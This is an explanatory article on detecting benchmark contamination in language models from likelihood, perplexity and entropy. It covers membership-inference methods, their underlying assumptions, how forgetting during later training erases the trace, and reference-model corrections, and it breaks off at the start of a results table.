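# Detecting training-data contamination from a language model's likelihood and entropy: the methods and their limits

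## Contamination and what a model's output probabilities record

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a large collection of documents, much of it copied from the web, and then measure its abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. For instance, MMLU contains thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems. People read a benchmark score as an estimate of how well the model would do on new questions of the same kind. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, or close versions of them, in a model's training data, and it can make this estimate too high.

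In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) define contamination formally. Let $D_M$ be the training data of a model $M$, and let $b(x,x')$ equal 1 when two items count as the same and 0 otherwise. Item $x$ contaminates the model if $D_M$ contains at least one $x'$ with $b(x,x')=1$. The result depends on the choice of $b$, since a strict one accepts only identical text and a looser one also accepts paraphrases. They call contamination full when every item of a dataset meets the condition and partial when at least one does, so "a contaminated benchmark" can mean that one question in a thousand meets it or that all of them do.

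*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test items get into training data: scraped copies of the benchmark's own files, blog posts and solution write-ups, fine-tuning sets with benchmark-like questions, and deliberate inclusion by developers to raise their leaderboard scores. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text to measure how much of this material is on the web. They counted a test item as dirty when at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared in a corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus for pretraining, 27.7% of the MMLU items they sampled were dirty. The problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, are too recent for that corpus, but three of the 30 were in a web crawl from January 2025.

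Anyone with access to a model's training corpus can search it for contamination, but outsiders usually lack that access. When Fu and colleagues checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024, none had a publicly disclosed training set. Researchers are therefore interested in detectors that need only a model's outputs, especially the probabilities it assigns to text.

### Loss, perplexity and token entropy

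A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary $V$ of perhaps 50,000 to 130,000 entries. Given the tokens so far, written $x_{<t}$, it computes a probability $p(v \mid x_{<t})$ for every candidate $v$ in the vocabulary, and these add up to 1. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Such products shrink fast, so it is usual to take logarithms and average. The result is the loss, or negative log-likelihood, of a text with $T$ tokens:

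$$\text{loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A low loss means the model predicted the text well. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^{\text{loss}(x)}$. A perplexity of 2.5 corresponds to choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens at each step.

Token entropy measures the model's uncertainty before the next token arrives:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

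Entropy is a sum over all candidate tokens, whereas the loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose that token had probability 0.4. The entropy is 0.67 nats if one other token had the remaining 0.6, and 3.13 nats if sixty other tokens had 0.01 each. The actual token contributes the same amount to the loss in both cases.

Averaging discards information too. Here are the probabilities that a model might give to the actual tokens of two ten-token texts:

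| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Text B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

For text A, the ten values of $-\log p$ add up to 9.23, which gives a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.52. Each token of text B contributes 0.916, which gives a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.50. Three quarters of A's loss comes from the tokens in positions 5 and 9, and the model assigned high probability to the other eight, while B's loss is spread evenly across its tokens. A detector that uses only loss or perplexity cannot detect this difference.

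All these quantities come from the model's output. The auditor sends the model text and gets back text, perhaps with probabilities. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, define a setting in which the detector may query the model but has no access to its internal states, gradients or training data. Access still varies widely within that limit. Computing entropy requires the whole distribution at each position, while computing loss requires only the probability of each actual token in a text the auditor supplies. An auditor who receives only text can compute neither exactly, and can only sample several answers to one question and compare them.

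### How training sets the probabilities

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. Developers train the model on a corpus of often trillions of tokens, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) at each step to lower the loss on the current text. An auditor who computes the loss on a suspect item is therefore measuring the same quantity that training lowered on every text in the corpus. Developers may also divide pretraining into several parts. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a model with public training data, describes a main run followed by a midtraining stage and then an extension to longer documents.

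Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. For a prompt $q$ and an answer $r$ of $K$ tokens, the training loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{K} \log p(r_t \mid q, r_{<t})$$

The sum includes only the answer's tokens. If a developer fine-tunes on a benchmark, training raises the probability of the answers given the questions, and any change in the probability of the questions is a side effect. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the one for the open model OLMo 2 contains 939,344 prompts. Many training recipes, including OLMo 2's, then add preference tuning on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

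In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, the model writes its own attempts at a problem instead of imitating a written answer. A program checks the final result against the known one, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes rewarded attempts more likely. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for straying from a reference version of the model. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, scores each attempt against the others sampled for the same question. A benchmark problem can therefore be used in training without the model being trained to predict the problem's text. Tao and colleagues argue that this breaks the link between exposure and high likelihood on which most detectors depend. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*,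 for example, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement learning data of Olmo 3. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

Each training stage starts from the finished model of the previous stage, as *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes for OLMo 2. An item can therefore enter at any stage, and later training updates a model that already carries any trace the item left. Exposure means that an item was used in training, at any stage and in any form. An exposed item is a member of the training data, and a comparable item that was not used is a non-member. Membership inference tries to determine from the model's behaviour whether an item is a member.

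### Exposure, memorisation and inflation

Discussions of contamination often conflate three claims: that an item was in the training data, that the model memorised it, and that the benchmark score is inflated, meaning higher than it would otherwise have been. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use "memorisation" to mean that a model gives a specific training sequence unusually high probability. Inflation concerns the model's answers and scores. Experiments in which researchers deliberately added test items to the training data show that the three claims are not always true together.

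Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted benchmark questions into the training data of small models. A model with 774 million parameters (adjustable weights) that was trained on each question four times answered 65% of them correctly, against 49% of comparable held-out questions. Further training on fresh text closed the gap for a model of 124 million parameters that had seen the questions early in a long run, even for questions repeated 144 times. A replication in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found forgetting, but a statistically significant effect remained for questions repeated 144 times.

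Contamination can also lower a model's loss on a test set without noticeably raising its score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on corpora containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With a single copy, almost all the models reached a lower loss on the test set than the estimated minimum for a clean corpus with unlimited computing power. That minimum is extrapolated from very small models, so the comparison is less certain than it sounds. The share of problems solved stayed near the clean baseline up to about ten copies and rose sharply only at around a hundred. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers eliminated the gain.

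A model that has memorised an answer will not necessarily use it. *Data Contamination* (2022), an early study of BERT, a model that fills in masked words, found that recalling labels from pretraining did not guarantee performance on the task itself. A model can also have a lower loss on a text from its training data without being able to reproduce it word for word. In *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a model with 8 billion parameters showed a measurable drop in loss on Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in its training data, but a difference in verbatim recall appeared only at sixteen repetitions. Cooper and colleagues therefore do not treat a failure to extract a text as evidence that it was absent from training.

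Contamination raises some benchmark scores more than others. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. The first trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. The second trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three full copies of those benchmarks and averaged 53.3%. On AIME 2025, the first scored 21.7% and the second 40.0%. On AMC23, another set of competition problems, both scored 77.5%, although the second had trained on every question.

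Contamination can also raise scores on items that were not in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. A detector that correctly classified an item from the unseen half as unseen would not show that the score on it was too high.

Loss most directly reflects memorisation. To infer from memorisation that a model was exposed to the data, an auditor needs five premises, concerning trace, specificity, baseline, persistence and access. Even a sound inference of exposure does not establish how much the model's score is inflated.

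### The forms exposure takes

Test items rarely enter a corpus in one standard form. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the dirty items from their search by what the matching document contained, and the third column of the table below shows the results for the January 2025 crawl. The last column comes from *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* by Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026). They continued training Pythia-160m, a small open model, on text that included four copies of each question in a reading-comprehension set, then measured how far the loss on exposed items differed from the loss on held-out ones, beyond any gap also found in a matched run on clean text.

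| Form of exposure | What the training data holds | Share of dirty items | Trace in a small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Question and answer as in the benchmark | 58% | 1.01 |
| Question with reworded answer | Original question, answer in ordinary prose | 6.2% | not measured |
| Question only | Original question, no answer | 30.2% | not measured |
| Paraphrase | Reworded item with the same answer | outside an exact search | 0.70 |
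| Answer only | Answer or explanation without the question | outside a search for questions | −0.01 |

About 3% of the dirty items were false matches, mostly short questions that happened to occur in unrelated text. In DCLM-baseline, the verbatim share was higher (82.6%) and the question-only share was lower (10.9%). *DCR* (2025) puts exposure with and without the label on separate levels. This distinction matters for inflation because a question without its answer may lower the loss on the question but gives the model no answer to recall.

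In the last column, the ranking is more reliable than the ratios, because Shihab and colleagues did not match the amount of training text across forms. Items with shuffled word order scored 0.44, below paraphrases. Exposure to answers alone was indistinguishable from clean training, even though a model could learn from an answer without its question.

The evidence conflicts on whether training on paraphrased test items raises benchmark scores. Wei and colleagues pretrained models on paraphrased MMLU questions, and the models failed on the originals. Spiesberger and colleagues raised MuSR scores by about 20 points by training on semantic duplicates, which are items that share a test item's logical core but are worded differently, so that a model that learns to solve one can solve the other. Wei and colleagues scattered short multiple-choice items through pretraining, whereas Spiesberger and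 colleagues fine-tuned a finished model on worked solutions from a stronger one. Late training on full reasoning probably explains the gains, though neither study separates the effect of timing from that of reasoning. Semantic duplicates are also common. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one in the Olmo 3 data that Spiesberger and colleagues searched, and no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had confirmed.

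*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) extends the term further, to "domain-level" contamination, where the training data come from the same distribution as the test, for example from the other half of the same benchmark, but need not include any test items. The MuSR result shows that training on such data can raise a score, but it is not contamination in the sense of training on test items or close versions of them.

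### Measuring a detector: AUC and the true-positive rate

To test a detector, researchers score known members and non-members and measure how well the scores separate the two groups. The most common measure is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random member above a random non-member, so a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The other measure is the true-positive rate (TPR) at a 5% false-positive rate (FPR). Researchers set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of non-members, then report the share of members it catches, which would also be 5% if it were guessing.

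A detector can have a high AUC but a low true-positive rate when few false positives are allowed. Suppose that a fifth of the non-members are formulaic texts that any model predicts well, and that these score above every member, while the other non-members score below every member. The AUC is 0.80, but a threshold that admits only 5% of non-members is above every member's score, so the detector identifies none of them. A detector that places 30% of members above every non-member and ranks the remaining texts at random has an AUC of only 0.65, but it identifies about a third of the members at a 5% false-positive rate.

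The second kind of detector is more useful for contamination because each flag is a claim that the model was trained on that item. Even with a 5% false positive rate, a detector would wrongly flag fifty items, on average, in a benchmark of a thousand clean ones.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows the problem in a real image classifier, trained on half of a set of 50,000 pictures. Guessing "member" whenever the loss was low gave 60% accuracy overall. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where that guess should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, while "non-member" was right for every picture in the 1% with the highest loss. The method succeeded by recognising pictures that the classifier had not trained on, and at any false-positive rate below 20% it identified members no better than chance. Carlini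 and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a much lower false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, where this method identified no members.

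## Why a low loss is taken as a sign of exposure

Pretraining lowers a model's loss on the texts in its corpus, so an unusually low loss on a benchmark question gives an auditor some reason to suspect exposure. Most output-based detectors start from this inference. Its weak point is judging whether a loss is unusually low, because the auditor sees only one loss and has to estimate what it would have been if the model had never trained on the question.

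### The loss-threshold attack

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) formalized this inference in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. They wanted to know whether an outsider could find out that a person's record was in a model's training data. In their guessing game, a model is trained on a set $S$ drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A coin flip then decides whether an example $z$ is drawn from $S$ or afresh from $\mathcal{D}$. The attacker gets $z$ and access to the model, and guesses where $z$ came from. The attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

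Their simplest attack assumes only that the loss $\ell$ never exceeds some bound $B$. The attacker answers "non-member" with probability $\ell(z)/B$, so examples with a high loss usually get that answer. On training examples, the average chance of that answer is the mean training loss divided by $B$, and on fresh examples it is the mean fresh loss divided by $B$. The advantage is the difference:

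$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}[\ell(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim S}[\ell(z)]}{B}$$

The numerator is the generalisation gap, which is how much worse the model does on new examples than on its training examples. Suppose a classifier labels every training image correctly but only 80% of new ones. The loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the attacker answers "member" whenever the label is right. This rule catches every member and wrongly flags 80% of non-members, so the advantage is 0.2, the same as the gap.

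The loss-threshold attack is a version without the randomness that labels an example a member whenever its loss is below a fixed value. Yeom and colleagues set that value to the average training loss, which developers often publish, and tested the attack on image classifiers with equal numbers of members and non-members. It caught over 99% of members in all three datasets. On handwritten digits, only 50.5% of the examples it labeled members were members, so it must have flagged nearly all the non-members too. Such classifiers label digits about equally well whether or not they have trained on them. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in a hundred categories, 87.4% of the examples it labeled members were members.

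With no generalisation gap, the randomised attack is no better than guessing. A loss threshold could still do better than guessing, because members' losses could be more spread out than non-members' around the same mean. But if the two distributions are identical, the loss carries no information about membership.

Membership can still leak in other ways. Yeom and colleagues altered a training procedure to plant coded examples in the data. Once the networks were large enough, an attacker with the key identified members with an advantage of at least 0.9, however small the gap was. A missing gap therefore defeats attacks that use the loss on the item itself, but not all attacks.

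The formula does not apply exactly to language models, because $-\log p$ has no upper bound, but detection still depends on a gap in loss. The relevant gap is the one for the items under audit. Wei and colleagues inserted test questions, book passages and biographies into the Hubble models' pretraining data. In their largest run, these made up 0.016% of the tokens, far too little to noticeably affect the average loss over the corpus, yet the loss alone perfectly separated questions inserted 64 times from held-out questions.

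### The five premises

In the guessing game, members and non-members come from the same distribution, so any systematic difference in loss comes from training. Someone auditing a real model has no such guarantee. Auditors often assume instead that the model gives every seen item a probability of at least some threshold $\xi$ and every unseen item a lower one. Fu and colleagues state this assumption formally and report that seven of the 50 papers in their review rely on it. It is a much stronger assumption than a lower average loss on seen items, and Fu and colleagues note that loss also depends on a text's domain and simplicity.

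It helps to compare the audited model $M$ with a hypothetical model $M_0$, trained in the same way but without the suspect items. For any text $x$, let $\Delta(x)$ be the amount by which those items lowered the loss:

$$\text{loss}_M(x) = \text{loss}_{M_0}(x) - \Delta(x)$$

The auditor measures the left-hand side and wants to draw a conclusion about $\Delta(x)$. This takes five premises:

1. Trace: training on the item raised the probability of the very text that the auditor scores.
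2. Specificity: training raised that probability more than it raised the probability of comparable unseen texts.
3. Baseline: the auditor knows what the score would be without exposure.
4. Persistence: later training left the difference in place.
5. Access: the auditor can obtain the probabilities that the score requires.

Trace means that $\Delta(x)$ is positive just after the model trains on $x$. This can fail after supervised fine-tuning if the auditor scores the question instead of the answer, and Tao and colleagues argue that it can also fail after reinforcement learning. Specificity means that $\Delta(x)$ exceeds $\Delta(y)$ for a comparable unseen text $y$. The baseline is $\text{loss}_{M_0}(x)$, and measuring it directly would require retraining the model without the suspect items. Persistence means that $\Delta(x)$ is still positive in the released model. Access means that the auditor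 can compute $\text{loss}_M(x)$.

If trace or persistence fails, an auditor misses real exposure. If specificity or baseline fails, the auditor can also make a false accusation. A low loss is therefore open to more objections as evidence for exposure than a high loss is as evidence against it, but a high loss still does not rule out exposure.

### Four hard cases

The figures in this table are invented, but they show how the premises can come apart. Losses are in nats per token.

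| Text | In training? | Loss without exposure | Drop $\Delta$ | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous passage, a thousand copies | Yes | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Cliché | No | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| New item from a seen template | No | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Random string, one copy | Yes | 10.8 | 0.3 | 10.5 |

A loss threshold high enough to flag the random string also flags the cliché and the new item. Lowering it enough to exclude those two leaves only the famous passage flagged.

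A cliché can have a low loss even if the model never saw the text being tested, because the model learned to predict such phrases from many other texts. An auditor who uses an absolute threshold would mistake this low loss for a sign of exposure. Corrections for predictable text try to estimate what the loss would have been without exposure. Even a word-for-word completion can mislead. *Train Once, Answer All* describes an experiment that removed 1,000 chosen sequences from a model's pretraining data, and the model still completed 74.4% of them verbatim. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how models change during training, concludes that many apparent cases of memorisation after a single exposure are reconstructions of templated or frequent text.

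The random string has a clear baseline. If someone draws tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model that has not trained on the string can do better on average than $\log 50{,}000$, or about 10.8 nats per token. A loss well below that figure would be strong evidence of exposure, even if it were still very high. The trace premise is doubtful, because one exposure may not lower the loss enough to measure. *Train Once, Answer All* tested this by adding unusual tokens to the ends of dialogues. Rare tokens were the easiest for the model to memorise, followed by tokens to which another model assigned low probability, and random tokens were the hardest. Dialogues with a rare token gave some signal after a single appearance, whereas the loss on ordinary dialogues gave none.

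A famous passage satisfies trace easily. Its loss shows that the model trained on the passage, but not necessarily that it trained on a benchmark that quotes the passage. A hypothetical $M_0$ without the benchmark would still have trained on the other copies, so the correct baseline for the benchmark item is already low. Bordt and colleagues found this kind of overlap when they searched a 100-billion-token web corpus for benchmark questions. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, many of the overlaps were in the passages, which are the same whichever answer is right. An auditor who scores passage, question and answer as one text could mistake a widely copied encyclopedia entry for a leaked test.

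Low loss is not specific to texts a model has seen, because training on a template also lowers the loss on unseen texts that follow it. Wei and colleagues inserted synthetic biographies into training data, each listing nine facts about an invented person in a fixed pattern. The resulting models gave even unseen biographies a higher likelihood than matching models trained without any biographies. An auditor who used one of those clean models as a baseline would see a lower loss on every biography, and could wrongly conclude that the unseen ones had been in the training data. Comparing seen biographies with held-out ones from the same template avoids this error, since both benefit from the familiar pattern.

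Ordinary benchmark questions seem to have less in common with one another, as long as there are no near-duplicates. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in all the benchmarks they used, including two items in one test that both ask how to close a cabinet. They removed the near-duplicates and trained a model until it answered over 97% of its contaminated questions correctly. The model scored 42.2% on 10,000 held-out questions, compared with 41.9% for a clean model. These scores measure accuracy, and training could still lower the loss on held-out questions slightly without changing any answers.

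### Repetition, model size and timing

Repetition in the training data is the best-documented influence on the trace a text leaves. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned texts to appear between zero and 256 times in pretraining, so members and non-members differed only in exposure. The table shows the AUC of the plain loss for their 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
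|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| Synthetic biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MMLU questions | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When a text appears once in the training data, its loss is barely better than guessing at showing that the model trained on it. At 64 copies, the loss is close to perfect. These counts depend on the size of the training set. The same number of copies left a weaker trace when Wei and colleagues spread them through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and commercial models train on many trillions.

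Single copies may still leave a trace despite the near-random result. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that attacks using reference models can succeed on pretrained language models. The attacker trains these additional models to estimate how the loss on an item depends on exposure. The success of these attacks suggests that some traces exist but are small compared with the ordinary variation in loss between texts. The main obstacle would then be estimating the baseline loss for each text.

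Verbatim recall also increases with repetition. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that recall grew in proportion to the logarithms of the number of copies, the model's size and the prompt's length. The effect of size also appeared in other models and datasets, but the effect of duplication was less regular there. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports logarithmic growth, followed by saturation, for models trained from left to right.

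Larger models need fewer copies of a text to recall it. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters needed about 64 exposures to recall long stretches of book text, and models with 3 billion and 8 billion needed fewer. Wei and colleagues found the same ordering for every kind of text they inserted.

The timing of exposure also affects memorisation. When Wei and colleagues confined the insertions to the first quarter of pretraining, the final model showed no memorisation of them on their tests. When they confined them to the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the same copies were spread over the whole run. Bordt and colleagues, however, found that questions whose copies were by chance spread evenly through training raised accuracy more than questions whose copies fell mostly near the end. They placed every copy at random and compared the chance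 differences in average position, while Wei and colleagues packed all the copies into one quarter. Wei and colleagues' experiment is the more direct test of recency, and its result suggests that late exposure has more effect, but spacing may still matter among items that appear throughout training.

### How later training erases the trace

To measure how contamination fades, Bordt and colleagues trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on web text with questions from seven benchmarks inserted at random positions. They held out 10,000 questions and repeated the others between 4 and 144 times. They calculated the effect of contamination as the difference in accuracy between the repeated and held-out questions.

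The length of training can be expressed in multiples of "Chinchilla", the amount of data that one study recommended, which is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Training on much more than that is now normal. Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, was trained on over ten times the Chinchilla amount.

With the data fixed at 7 billion tokens, four copies raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest. With the model fixed at 124 million parameters, more data reduced the gain. Twelve copies raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount, but at fifteen times that amount the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

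To test whether forgetting explained this, they inserted all the copies between the first and second Chinchilla (2.5 billion tokens each) of a long run, then continued on clean text. The difference in loss between contaminated and held-out questions rose sharply during the insertions and then shrank. After one more Chinchilla, accuracy was still higher on the contaminated questions, however many times they had been repeated. The gap in accuracy closed completely only after five. When the model cycled through the same 100 million tokens instead of seeing new text, the difference in loss stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

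They saw the same pattern in a larger model. They inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and accuracy on the benchmarks rose by 17 points on average. Resuming normal pretraining for 13% of the remaining run removed 87% of the gain. Accuracy on two of the benchmarks no longer differed significantly from the clean model's, while the other two remained inflated by about 2 points. The 1-billion-parameter version followed nearly the same curve but needed about a sixth as many tokens, in line with its size. Larger models therefore pick up contamination from fewer copies and take longer to lose it.

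Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each training step. With learning rate $\gamma_i$ at step $i$ and decay parameter $\lambda$, the direct contribution of an old update shrinks over the following $T$ steps by the factor

$$w = \prod_{i=1}^{T} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda)$$

For instance, an update falls to 1% of its original size after about 154,000 steps with a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay parameter of 0.1. Bordt and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$, and the model forgot the contaminated questions faster than $w$ shrank for all four. If that holds generally, the formula gives a conservative estimate of forgetting in models that are too expensive to retrain. By this estimate, OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of its run, and Llama 3 405B had forgotten the first 10%.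 The estimate is only a heuristic, since early data also influence the course of later training.

*Train Once, Answer All* later replicated the experiment, with mostly the same results. It retrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla amount. Four copies of each question spread through the run raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. When questions were inserted only early in the run, the effects of four and 144 copies were still significant after further training on five times the Chinchilla amount, but the effects of the intermediate numbers of copies were not. The paper attributes this to differences between the groups of questions.

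These experiments used exact copies of benchmark questions, and Bordt and colleagues warn that a model may forget random strings at a different rate. They also define complete forgetting by accuracy. Contamination can lower the loss without changing the score, so a small difference in loss may remain after the score is no longer inflated. If a question appeared a few times early in a long training run, an auditor may well find no trace of it, but the score is then unlikely to be much inflated either. Much less training remains to erase contamination that enters in midtraining or fine-tuning.

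## Correcting for how predictable a text is

Several scores try to correct for the low loss of clichés and other predictable text, and so to satisfy the baseline premise.

Each score replaces $\text{loss}_{M_0}(x)$, the unknown loss without exposure, with an estimate $B(x)$. Subtracting the estimate from the measured loss gives

$$\text{loss}_M(x) - B(x) = -\Delta(x) + \big[\text{loss}_{M_0}(x) - B(x)\big]$$

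Here $\Delta(x)$ is again the drop caused by exposure, and the bracket is the error in the estimate. An error of the same size on every text shifts all the scores equally, so it doesn't change their order. Errors that vary between texts can change the order, and when $\Delta(x)$ is small, even a modest error can hide the drop.

### Compressed length and token frequency

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, searched for training data in text that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had generated. Ranking the outputs by perplexity gave many false positives, such as the same sentence repeated over and over. To correct for this, they compressed each text with zlib, a general-purpose program that replaces repeated strings with short references, and divided:

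$$\text{zlib score}(x) = \frac{\text{loss}(x)}{\text{compressed length of } x}$$

A low score suggests that the model saw the text in training. Repetitive text compresses to a very small size, which makes the denominator small and the score high, so the method no longer flags it.

The correction worked well on GPT-2's own output. Of 100 plainly sampled texts selected by perplexity, 9 were memorised, compared with 59 of 100 selected by the zlib score. When GPT-2 was prompted with snippets of web pages, the figures were 39 and 67. These figures are for text that the model generated, so they do not measure how well the score would work on benchmark questions supplied by an auditor.

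The compressed length reflects little more than repetition within the text. A cliché without repeated strings compresses about as poorly as a technical sentence of the same length, so the cliché keeps most of the advantage it gets from being predictable. The score also depends on the text's length, because the loss is an average per token and the compressed length is a total. A text twice as long has about the same loss but nearly twice the compressed length, which almost halves its score. Carlini and colleagues avoided this by comparing samples of 256 tokens each, but benchmark questions vary in length, and the longer ones would look more suspicious whether or not the model was trained on them.

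Compression also takes no account of which words are common in the language. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, took this information from a public corpus. Models tend to give common words a high probability whether or not they have trained on the text, so a high probability on a rare word is better evidence of exposure. Their method, DC-PDD, first counts how often each token occurs in about 15 gigabytes of web text, adding one to every count so that no frequency is zero. With $f(x_i)$ as the frequency of token $x_i$ and $a$ as a cap, each token scores

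$$\alpha_i = \min\big(-p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \log f(x_i),\; a\big)$$

The text's score is the average of $\alpha_i$ over the first occurrence of each distinct token. Later occurrences are excluded because tokens become easier to predict once they have appeared. A high score suggests that the model was trained on the text. A token with probability 0.5 scores 2.3 before the cap if it makes up one in a hundred tokens of the corpus, and 6.9 if it makes up one in a million.

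Token frequencies ignore context. "Aires" is rare in English, but any good model predicts it after "Buenos", so an unseen text about Argentina could score highly. The cap, which is meant to stop a few tokens from dominating the average, is also hard to set. Zhang and colleagues set it to 10 for passages from books but to 0.01 for Wikipedia articles and Chinese patents. At 10, it affects only rare tokens that the model predicts confidently. At 0.01, most tokens reach the cap once their probability exceeds roughly 0.1% to 0.3%, so the score is close to the share of distinct tokens above that level, and word frequency hardly matters. DC-PDD then behaves somewhat like Min-K%, which scores a text only by its least likely tokens. An auditor who doesn't already know which texts were in the training data has no obvious way to choose between the two settings.

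On the book passages, DC-PDD had an AUC of 0.725 with GPT-3, while perplexity had an AUC of 0.635. The members were older than the non-members, so some of that performance may come from the difference in date.

### A reference model

A second language model can estimate predictability better than a compression program or a table of word frequencies, because it takes context into account. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues divided the audited model's loss by the loss of this reference model. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, describe the correction as a subtraction:

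$$\text{score}(x) = \text{loss}_M(x) - \text{loss}_R(x)$$

Researchers also call this a likelihood ratio. For a text of $T$ tokens, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is $T$ times the difference between their losses, so dividing the probabilities corresponds to subtracting the losses, not dividing them.

Here is an invented example, with losses in nats per token:

| Text | In training? | Audited model | Clean reference | Difference | Exposed reference | Difference |
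|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliché | No | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.1 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Technical passage | Yes | 2.4 | 3.1 | −0.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The cliché has the lower raw loss, so it looks more like a member. But the clean reference also predicts the cliché well, so subtracting the reference's loss leaves only a small difference. The audited model's loss on the technical passage is 0.7 lower than the reference's, so the passage now ranks as more suspicious than the cliché. If the reference had also trained on the passage, its loss might be 2.4 as well. The difference would then be zero, and the cliché would again rank above the passage. Dividing the losses instead of subtracting them changes the ranking in the same way in both cases.

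If the reference model was also trained on the text, it hides the audited model's exposure, because the subtraction leaves only $\Delta(x) - \Delta_R(x)$, the audited model's drop minus the reference's. This is a serious risk for benchmarks, since developers train their models on many of the same web pages.

Carlini and colleagues suggested either training the reference model on separate data or using a much smaller model trained on the same data, which should have memorised less. However, the smaller model may also have memorised a text that appeared many times.

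A clean reference can produce false positives if it differs from the audited model in other ways. Suppose the audited model trained on far more mathematics than the reference, and its loss on an unseen problem is 1.8 against the reference's 2.6. The difference of −0.8 looks more suspicious than the −0.7 for the passage that was in the training data. The ideal reference would differ from the audited model only in exposure to the text, but that model is $M_0$.

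Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on news summaries, tweets and Wikipedia excerpts, and compared several references to measure how much the choice matters. The table shows the share of members that each score identified at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Reference | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 3.5% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
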